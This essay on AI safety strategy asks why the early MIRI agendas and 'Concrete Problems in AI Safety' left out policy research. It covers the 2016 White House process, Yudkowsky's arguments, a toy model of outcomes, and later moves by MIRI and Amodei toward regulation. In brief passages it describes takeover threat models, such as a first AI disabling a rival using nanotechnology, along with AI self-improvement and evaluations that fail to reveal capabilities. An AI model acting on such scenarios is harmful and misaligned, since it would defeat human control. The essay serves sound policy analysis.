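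OpenAI, where Schulman and by then Amodei worked, took nearly the opposite view of one policy. It expected AI to make most people permanently unemployable, with many of the changes coming suddenly, so it wanted the government to prepare in advance, as it does for natural disasters. Ian Goodfellow, who submitted OpenAI's comment, credits his colleagues without naming them, so it is unclear whether Amodei or Schulman contributed. The paper is better evidence, because Amodei and his co-authors wrote in it that research on policy, among other topics, was urgent. They are unlikely to have thought it should wait.

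### The White House's conclusion

The government published its conclusions on 12 October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that the government already regulated, such as cars and aircraft, the council wanted officials to start with the existing rules and ask whether they needed to adapt them. It also wanted the government to monitor AI progress around the world for early warning of changes that called for new policy.

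In a passage quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, the council said that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that for the time being the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not those concerns were justified. In its view, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, and invest in research on more advanced systems and how to manage the challenges they might bring. Six days earlier, Baum (2016) had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people worried about superintelligence and people worried about existing AI did not have to choose between the two concerns, because some actions would help with both.

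This is only partly right. Better security for today's systems would probably be useful later too. But a government that took the danger of a race seriously would also want to research how to prevent one, which concerns about privacy and self-driving cars alone would give it no reason to do. The council's phrase about managing challenges is vague enough to include such research.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and wrote that the recommendations about general AI "strike us as reasonable". It had asked for research funding and no broad regulation, and the council had recommended something close to that. MIRI, a small nonprofit, may also have been glad that the White House was discussing its subject at all. The reply confirms that MIRI saw no need for the government to make rules about superintelligence yet, but it does not show what MIRI thought of research on such rules.

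MIRI also quoted President Obama, who had told *Wired* that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that might show general AI was approaching. He said that if it was coming over three or five decades, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". MIRI did not comment on this, although it had argued in its 2014 agenda against leaving the problem to future generations.

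### "Why Start Now?"

In the last part of the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask the reader to imagine that, a few decades from now, somebody urgently needs a mature theory of corrigibility (how to build a system that lets people correct it) and the field has not advanced since 2014. They admit that their research may turn out to be irrelevant, but say that any work done in advance carries this risk. They see the choice as starting now or trying to develop all the theory at the last minute. They recommend working on problems "as soon as they look approachable", and suspect that people who would rather wait have a bias about wasted effort.

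The argument works just as well for policy. Suppose that in a few decades two governments urgently need a way to check that neither is secretly building a superintelligent system, and nobody has worked one out. They would have at least as much reason to regret the delay. Critch told the White House that alignment research had to begin early because a new field takes a long time to develop, which is presumably true of policy research too. Policy research might even need to start earlier than mathematical research, because governments also need time to act on what researchers find. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

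The argument applies only to problems that look approachable, but some policy problems looked approachable too. In his comment to the White House, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison called for a law requiring developers to disclose what their advanced AI systems are for and how they work. He pointed out that such a law is useless unless somebody can enforce it, and proposed research on detecting hidden systems by the energy, computer chips and network bandwidth they use. A researcher could have started on this in 2016 without knowing which algorithms the systems would run.

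### Theorems last longer than rules

The best reply is that foundational mathematics may stay useful whatever form AI takes, while an early rule may fit it badly and be hard to undo. In his comment, Soares gave the example of probability theory, which mathematicians developed long before modern machine learning and researchers now use to prove guarantees about learning systems.

A rule has to specify what it covers, and Soares noted that experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would consist of autonomous agents, decision support systems or teams of people and machines. If Congress had required a licence in 2016 for any program that learns by maximising a reward, the law would have covered a student's pole-balancing program and missed a dangerous system that learned in some other way. Companies that already had licences might have lobbied to keep the law because it held back new competitors.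 An irrelevant theorem does much less damage because people can ignore it.

This is a strong argument against writing rules early but a weak one against policy research, because a paper about licences doesn't oblige anybody to get one. Some policy research would also last, such as a mathematical model of a race between two developers, which doesn't depend on how their systems work. Some of the technical research might not last, since MIRI's second agenda assumes that advanced systems will resemble the machine learning of 2016, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about the machine learning of its day. Both groups of authors accepted some risk that their work would become obsolete, so they could hardly have rejected policy research for that reason alone. The argument fits the 2014 agenda better, because Soares and Fallenstein tried to choose problems that almost any advanced system would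 raise.

The reply is more convincing if limited to practical policy research, much of which depends on who is building AI. That can change quickly. A detailed plan from December 2014 for getting the leading developers to cooperate would have left out OpenAI, which started a year later. A researcher could have avoided this problem by studying what nearly all races between developers have in common, but officials would probably have found the results less useful.

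Soares and Fallenstein might have found this argument persuasive, but they never made it. Six months after the agenda came out, Soares said that somebody should be doing policy work, so he probably didn't think it was too early to start.

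## Was policy expected to fail without a technical solution?

Someone can think policy research is timely and still expect the policies to fail. The usual argument is that if a government ordered developers to build only safe systems, they couldn't obey unless somebody knew how to build one. If it banned advanced systems altogether, somebody would eventually build one anyway, so the ban would only postpone the problem. On this view, researchers should first find out how to build a safe system.

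Some rules can't be obeyed without a technical solution. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec recommended laws requiring every AGI to include programming that keeps it safe and subservient to people. No developer could have complied with such laws. But the Alignment Forum's *Regulation and AI risk* describes a proposal by Yampolskiy and Fox for boards that would review AGI research, as university boards review medical research. A board can reject a project without knowing how to make it safe, just as a medicines regulator can refuse a dangerous drug without knowing of a better one.

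If nobody can build a safe system, such a board would have to turn down every advanced project, so the rule would amount to a ban. The argument depends mostly on whether a ban could last. Regulation would have to be global to succeed, according to the Alignment Forum page, and countries might race each other. Partly for this reason, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should fund research rather than try to regulate AGI.

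### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky makes a version of the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a few people defect. A majoritarian one needs the support of most of a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations. A local one needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a specific task.

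Yudkowsky thinks halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he calls impossible. He calls slowing one down a "difficult majoritarian strategy", which sometimes works if people have decades to build a movement and some luck. Speeding up a useful technology, such as a method for making AI safe, can be done locally, without majority support. He says raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

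This comparison is a bit unfair to politics because it compares the cost of one strategy with the success of another. The $100 million would pay for an attempt at a safe design, and Yudkowsky himself calls designing one a technical challenge of "extreme difficulty". He should have compared the chance of changing world politics with the chance of solving the technical problem in time.

The chapter does describe a use for laws. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it would be enough for most developers to behave well. Laws could require developers to report publicly how they plan to make their systems friendly, or penalise them if their systems cause damage. Yudkowsky thinks this might work "so long as someone knows how to build a stable Friendly AI".

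He did not expect that situation. He thought the first AI to pass some threshold would more likely decide the outcome for everybody. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its rival, use this to develop nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and then disable the rival. A majority of friendly systems would be no help, but somebody would need to get the design right only once and in one place. They would have to do so on the first try.

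Yudkowsky also argues for preparing for a very rapid jump in intelligence even though it may not happen, because a design that stays safe during such a jump should also stay safe during a slower rise. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and the technical work would still be useful.

This has two problems. First, Sotala and Yampolskiy note that slow progress might be just as dangerous, because many AIs would compete and the ones least burdened with goals like respecting human values might win. A safe design would then exist, but developers would have a reason not to use it, and somebody would have to change that incentive. Second, majoritarian strategies take decades, according to Yudkowsky, so it may be too late to switch to one if nobody starts until progress is clearly gradual.

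### "AI is just beyond them"

Yudkowsky began an October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

He presented this as an observation, without much theory behind it. He said he would accept that he had been wrong about nobody working on friendly AI if it came out that the National Security Agency had secretly been running a much more advanced project on it. He would also have been more optimistic if he had expected warning from a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on a chart, but he did not.

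In MIRI's transcript, governments come up when Karnofsky suggests turning friendly AI into a large academic field. Yudkowsky says he can't see how everybody could learn to build a friendly AI without somebody having learned to build a dangerous one five years earlier. Karnofsky replies that people have sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often after a government took control of it.

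Yudkowsky then brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky did not think a president would do so now. Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He thought it was not that hard to get powerful people's support once a technology had implications for national security.

Amodei disagreed too. He said that NASA took seriously the risks of asteroids and of orbital debris setting off a chain of collisions, and that the geneticist George Church had persuaded President Obama to spend $100 million. He also believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. He had found officials more worried than he thought was justified.

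Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the first three but not nanotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them".

Amodei's examples show that officials will listen to scientists about unfamiliar dangers, but they are weaker evidence that governments would restrain a valuable technology. Nobody profits from asteroids, and Church was asking for money, not for limits on research. The DARPA case is closest, but an agency can turn down a grant much more easily than it can stop companies in several countries. Yudkowsky also worried that AI leaders might well get $100 million out of politicians by saying that AI would help against terrorists, while safety would be harder to explain. In that case, getting the government's attention could make things worse.

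Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought a long delay would be extremely valuable, but Yudkowsky did not expect to get one. When Steinhardt described an AI that only answers questions, Yudkowsky guessed that a version without goals of its own would take 50 years longer to develop than a friendly AI. He added that he thought people could do almost anything in 200 years. Muehlhauser said several approaches would open up if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI and do it "the safest, slowest way possible".

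### How policy-makers had handled other risks

Karnofsky suggested at the meeting that it would be good to look at how earlier dangerous technologies had turned out. MIRI had already made a start. A month before, it had published the first findings of a study by Jonah Sinick under the title *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*

Sinick and MIRI listed six ways a past event could resemble the invention of AGI: the threat arrives at an unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, dealing with it takes global coordination, dealing with it takes a lot of careful work in advance, policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

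| Case | How far Sinick got | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Initial findings | Too different: much less expected damage, most of it to poor people and not to policy-makers |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Shallow, based on one book | A small reason to worry about how policy-makers will handle AGI |
| Solar storms that damage power grids and satellites | Initial findings | Far too small to compare |
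| Eradication of smallpox | Initial findings | Only somewhat similar |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Very shallow: the first 100 pages of one book | Perhaps a surprisingly quick response |
| Cuban missile crisis | Very shallow | Many poor decisions, but only a guess about what follows |
| Cyberwarfare | Very shallow | Experts disagree, and a proper view would take dozens of hours |

The financial crisis was the most informative case. It hurt a very wide range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick thought that some officials had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and that some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. A reader of the copy that MIRI posted on the discussion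 site LessWrong added that people had been making money before the crisis and did not want that to end, which might also be true of AI.

MIRI wrote that it could not yet draw any confident conclusions, which seems right for a study that relied on part of a book for one case and a single book for another. Sinick's study was also meant to help MIRI judge how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other concerns, not whether technical work should come before policy. If policy-makers are likely to handle AI badly, that is as much a reason to help them do better as it is to find a solution that doesn't need them.

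In two of the cases, the technical solution came first and was not enough, though Sinick did not use them to make a point about the order of the work. People knew how to limit borrowing by banks before 2008, but regulators were lax anyway. Doctors had had a smallpox vaccine since 1796, yet the disease was still killing about two million people a year in 1966, and it took a long international campaign to get rid of it.

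Nuclear weapons would have tested the argument better, because governments have limited their spread even though nobody knows how to make them safe. MIRI listed nuclear proliferation as a case to study later. A LessWrong reader thought the invention of nuclear weapons was "overwhelmingly" the best case, partly because a country could develop them in secret and gain a large advantage by being first.

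### When does technical work come first?

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument assumes. Let *t* be the chance that a technique for building safe AI exists in time, *a* the chance that developers adopt it if it does, and *h* the chance that the world holds off from building advanced AI if it does not. The chance of a good outcome is then

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *h*

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

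| | *t* | *a* | *h* | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.164 |
| A technique is likelier | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.212 |
| Adoption is likelier | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.254 |
| Holding off is likelier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

At the starting point, nearly all of the hope comes from the technique (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), and holding off adds only 0.014. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky sees the world roughly this way. But holding off adds so little because *h* is low, and a low number may have plenty of room to rise, so, as the table shows, it doesn't follow that people should work on *t*.

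Holding off does so much better than the technique in this table partly because *h* rises by 28 percentage points and *t* by only 10. A fairer comparison is between changes that do equal good. Raising *t* from 0.3 to 0.4 does about as much good as raising *h* from 0.02 to 0.09, or *a* from 0.5 to 0.66. Near the starting point, each percentage point of *h* adds 0.7 points to the chance of a good outcome, and each point of *t* adds 0.48. Technical work is therefore the better choice only if the same effort would raise *t* by about one and a half times as many points as *h*.

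That is easy to believe if one thinks *h* is nearly fixed. Otherwise, the difficulty of the technical problem is a reason against putting it first, because the less likely a technical solution is, the more often the outcome depends on holding off.

The model overstates the value of delay in one respect, because it counts holding off as a good outcome in itself. Yudkowsky compares a world that keeps building AIs to someone dealing cards from a deck, who will eventually deal the ace of clubs. A ban also becomes more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody evades it, it has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If stricter enforcement cuts the yearly chance to 1%, those figures rise to about 82% and 37%.

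If holding off only gives researchers a second try, *h* has to be multiplied by the chance that the second try works. With *h* at 0.3 and a second try no better than the first, the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.36 to about 0.18. Leaving *h* at 0.02 and raising *t* to 0.4 is slightly better, at about 0.20. But if the delay is long enough to make a technique 80% likely, having *h* at 0.3 gives about 0.23.

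The claim that delay only postpones the problem is therefore important if the delay is short or if nobody uses the extra time. But Yudkowsky thought that people could solve nearly anything in 200 years, so he could hardly have used the claim to argue against a long delay. The claim also makes policy work and technical research depend on each other, because researchers need time, and the time is much more useful if they are doing research.

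Adoption is the other weak point. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would expect a safe system only from a project with a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw at the time. MIRI could have avoided relying on other developers by building the system itself, but Muehlhauser acknowledged that people quite reasonably asked how a nonprofit could do that before anybody else built AGI. If somebody else built it first, MIRI's results would be useful only if that developer adopted them. Technical work can make adoption more likely, and Taylor and her co-authors hoped to make safe methods nearly as efficient as unsafe ones. But a developer who is a few weeks ahead of a rival may skip even an easy precaution, and a rule that binds both developers could then help more than a better algorithm.

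### Who held this view?

Neither of MIRI's agendas includes the argument that policy would fail without a technical solution. Yudkowsky was the clearest advocate of that argument, and he co-wrote only the 2016 agenda. His colleagues were less pessimistic about policy. Soares found building an aligned AI only slightly more promising than global coordination. When he advised the White House against broad regulation, he cited uncertainty and the benefits of AI and did not argue that rules would be futile.

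In a survey with Yampolskiy, Sotala, who gave MIRI as his affiliation, came close to reversing the order. The survey appeared on 19 December 2014, four days before MIRI released its first agenda. Sotala and Yampolskiy name regulation as one of the most promising proposals for the medium term, along with measures such as confining an AGI or building one that only answers questions. For the long term, they prefer proposals for the AGI's own design, such as having it learn human values. They also say it may be best to pursue several proposals at once.

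"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has six authors, and there is no good evidence that any of them expected policy to fail without a technical solution. Amodei argued against Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments at a meeting that Steinhardt also attended, but the transcript doesn't record Steinhardt's opinion on the subject. The other four do not seem to have discussed it publicly at the time. The paper calls research on policy, among other topics, urgent and promising, which suggests that its authors did not expect policy to fail.

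Amodei and Steinhardt also had less reason to think everything depended on a small group solving the problem by itself. Amodei suggested that many AIs that could end the world might first fail in some more ordinary way, because being safe and working properly are probably related. Steinhardt expected companies to work, for commercial reasons, on giving AI complicated goals. If they were right, ordinary progress would help raise *t*.

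A belief that policy work was futile would be a better reason for leaving it out of an agenda than a shortage of money or staff, since there is little point in listing problems for other people if solving them could make no difference. Yudkowsky may have thought this way about the 2016 agenda, though he never said so. It is a poor explanation for the 2014 agenda, because six months after that came out, Soares named policy work and international coordination as things somebody should be doing. MIRI later called for a halt to AI development, although Yudkowsky had described that kind of strategy as impossible in 2008.

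## What do the authors' later turns to policy reveal?

When Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, he expected to think "lots more about global coordination" and much less about specific mathematical problems. This seems to have been a plan for his own time rather than for the institute's. In the same question session, he listed MIRI's measures of success, such as papers, conferences attended, workshop participants, the size of the research team and progress on core technical problems, and none of them measured coordination. He thought MIRI might start a second research team with a different approach to alignment once the first was growing and running smoothly.

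He was also willing to give up time for better theory. He thought that a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's topics, would quite likely bring advanced AI closer. But he preferred ten years that ended with systems on solid foundations to twenty that ended with systems made from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". MIRI has since almost reversed this preference, and now describes its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI.

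After an organisation changes direction, even its own account can oversimplify its earlier choices. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) wrote that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on making advanced AI safe. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had given a fuller history. He said that MIRI began by trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, turned to alignment around 2003, and from about 2006 to 2012 mainly tried to build communities of people interested in rationality and existential risk. A fundraising page has to be short, but anyone who read only that version would think the 2014 agenda was technical because MIRI's work always had been, when MIRI had chosen to focus on mathematics less than two years earlier.

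### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI kept mainly to technical research for years after Soares's remark. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new projects that needed more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had largely failed. MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan, among other things. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He wanted the policy work to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI says it changed course because alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

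This explains why MIRI gave up its old plan better than it explains the timing. By late 2021 Yudkowsky had written that he saw no way out through hard work alone, yet MIRI did not turn to governments until 2023. Bourgon's account of 2023 is mostly about how other people reacted. Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models, and many non-specialist readers responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. OpenAI's GPT-4 had also impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, which made them think dangerous AI might need few further discoveries.

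Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. So MIRI was willing to make policy its main work despite odds it considered terrible, and low odds alone would have been a poor reason to leave policy questions out of a 2014 document.

### Expertise and lobbying

In 2023, before the announcement, one of MIRI's leaders had doubted that talking directly to policymakers should become an important focus, because it was pretty far outside the institute's expertise. A colleague added that MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and US tax law limits how much of such a charity's budget, including staff time, can go to lobbying. MIRI therefore planned to give technical advice to groups such as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), and did not expect to set up a policy division.

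The legal limit applies to lobbying for or against particular laws. It does not generally stop a charity from publishing research about which laws would work, so it cannot explain a gap in a research agenda. Lack of expertise is a more believable reason, since MIRI had hired mathematicians, but MIRI overcame it fairly quickly once it wanted to. By December 2025, its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington, and Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons (MIRI (2025)). In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute was looking for people with policy experience. MIRI would have found this much harder in 2014, when it had less money and far fewer people worked on AI policy.

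MIRI also found a part of policy close to what it already knew. Its Technical Governance Team says it studies technical questions in support of international agreements, better security at AI companies, regulation, and the ability to shut down dangerous projects if countries agree to do so. One of the team's papers is about evaluations, the tests that developers and governments use to find out what a model can do. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if the model fails, that does not prove it is harmless, because the testers may only have asked in the wrong way. A regulator who wants to rely on such tests needs to know this, and a computer scientist is well placed to explain it.

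The governance papers that MIRI lists include a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and a research agenda, "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction", which sets out policy questions for other researchers. Even now, MIRI put these questions in a separate agenda, so the 2014 authors might have said that policy belonged in another document, but MIRI did not publish one like this at the time.

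### Amodei's proposed law

Ten years after "Concrete Problems", Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". The word "required" brings in the law, which "Concrete Problems" left out of its account of accidents.

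Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, outlines legislation for frontier models (the most capable ones) in his essay. Stanton (2026) describes the five parts in some detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
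| Testing and auditing | Make models pass tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block a release, internal use or training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access to safety practices that an employee has |
| Speed limits | Keep AI from improving itself without people, perhaps by making companies wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
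| Pacing | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry |

Amodei argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because the public is at risk if even one of them defects. His argument resembles the warning about cutting corners that Soares and Fallenstein included in December 2014 and later removed.

Amodei and MIRI disagree about what governments should do with this power. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause soon and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

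Researchers can study part of this disagreement with a forecasting model. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but an agenda's policy section could include questions like this.

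Amodei's position also changed gradually, and mostly for reasons that arose after 2016. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) says that he was already advocating regulation to a Senate committee in July 2023. But in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that detailed laws would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could learn what to regulate. By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft.

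Amodei's interest in employment policy has changed less. The policy item in "Concrete Problems" was mostly about jobs, and the June essay has a long section on them. He suggests insurance for people who have to take worse-paid work, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and perhaps a basic income.

He also wrote his essays while running an AI company. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics objected that a draft Anthropic had reportedly shown to lawmakers in October limited government action to imminent catastrophic risks. The November essay proposes giving the government broader powers, including over training. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for each position, a company's views on laws it would have to obey are weak evidence of what six researchers thought about policy ten years earlier.

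Three of Amodei's co-authors took different paths. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, Olah has continued to study how neural networks work inside, and Christiano joined the government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. MIRI's governance team sent comments to the same institute, asking it to put more emphasis on how uncertain AI evaluations are. Christiano's job shows that he considered technical expertise useful to a government in 2024, but it is weak evidence of whether he would have wanted a section on policy in 2016, when the institute did not exist.

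### Judgements on the omission

In his November essay, Amodei links to "Concrete Problems" as an early attempt to understand and address AI's risks, but he does not say whether it should have covered policy. Olah later doubted that its problems were quite the right ones, without saying that law was missing.

In January 2024, Bourgon came closer to giving a reason for the omission, although he was explaining MIRI's strategy and not its agendas. He wrote that until recently MIRI had had much more hope in a solution through alignment than in an international agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be hard to reach and enforce. In June 2015, however, Soares had called building an aligned AI only *slightly* more promising than coordination. Bourgon may have been thinking of later years, or of Yudkowsky, who was more pessimistic about governments. He may also have remembered the difference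 as larger than it was, since a large difference makes the old strategy easier to defend. Soares's answer is better evidence about the 2014 agenda because he gave it much closer to the time.

Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy for years, considers another defence in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Nobody in 2013 could know how hard alignment would be, the defence goes, so MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI was worth trying in case alignment turned out to be easy. Dai expects this to seem plausible because MIRI changed course mainly in response to new evidence about the difficulty. Even if the defence justifies the plan, it does little to justify leaving out policy questions, since someone who doesn't know whether a problem is easy has a good reason to prepare for the case where it is hard.

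### How the candidate reasons fare

The authors' later interest in policy is only weak evidence that they first left it out because it was premature. Their interest did grow as powerful AI came nearer, at both MIRI and Anthropic, but we would expect that under nearly any explanation. When AI becomes powerful, politicians listen more and researchers find policy more respectable, so people who had avoided it because it seemed intractable or bad for their credibility would turn to it as well.

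A better test is whether they were waiting to learn which rules to write. Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 fits that explanation well, since lawmakers can't usefully require tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons until somebody knows what to test. MIRI's case is less clear. The idea of halting until people know how to proceed safely depends little on what researchers discovered after 2014, but enforcing a halt depends on it much more. Yudkowsky could propose a moratorium on large training runs in 2023 because the most capable models by then needed enormous amounts of computing, and few people could have been confident of that in 2014.

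The division-of-labour explanation is easier to disprove. If MIRI stayed out of policy because others were handling it, it should have had less reason to enter as policy groups multiplied. Those groups did multiply. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and became independent in 2021. But MIRI still entered policy, a few months before Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, so it was not simply replacing the group to which it had handed strategy ten years earlier.

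This explanation could still hold for either of two reasons. First, the new groups may mostly not have been doing what MIRI wanted. A commenter in 2023 thought that until recently virtually nobody in Washington had been arguing for a global moratorium, and that CAIP was trying to fill the gap. CAIP has since closed, and *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS means AI safety), by one of its former staff, calls for a successor that would speak frankly about catastrophic risks. Second, a team of mathematicians gives up little by writing policy papers once it no longer expects the mathematics to be ready in time. MIRI could therefore have been right both to leave policy to others in 2014 and to take it up in 2024.

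In a dissent published with the announcement, one of Bourgon's colleagues argued that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. But the colleague wanted much of that research to support regulation, for instance by working out safety standards and how to measure whether a developer meets them. By 2024 people at MIRI were debating how to contribute to policy, whereas in 2013 the choice had been between mathematics and strategy.

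If MIRI's agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out policy to gain credibility with AI researchers, we would expect policy to return once those researchers took safety seriously. MIRI noted that in 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most influential meetings, hosted its second workshop on technical AI governance. The kind of researchers Olah spent a long time persuading in 2016 now discuss governance at their own conference. This fits the explanation, but it would also have happened if nobody had worried that a page on policy would put them off.

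Finally, someone who believed that policy would fail without a technical solution, and then lost hope in the solution, could either despair or push for delay. MIRI's leaders did the first and then the second. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a mock announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. They began to push for delay only after the public reaction of 2023. By then MIRI had lowered its estimate of *t*, the chance of finding a technique in time, and had also raised its estimate of *h*, the chance that the world holds off. This order suggests that pessimism about governments had held back at least some people at MIRI, and that evidence could change their view.

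Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI so that people could find ways to make themselves smarter before returning to the technical problem. MIRI therefore did not later treat delay as a way to finish its old agenda.
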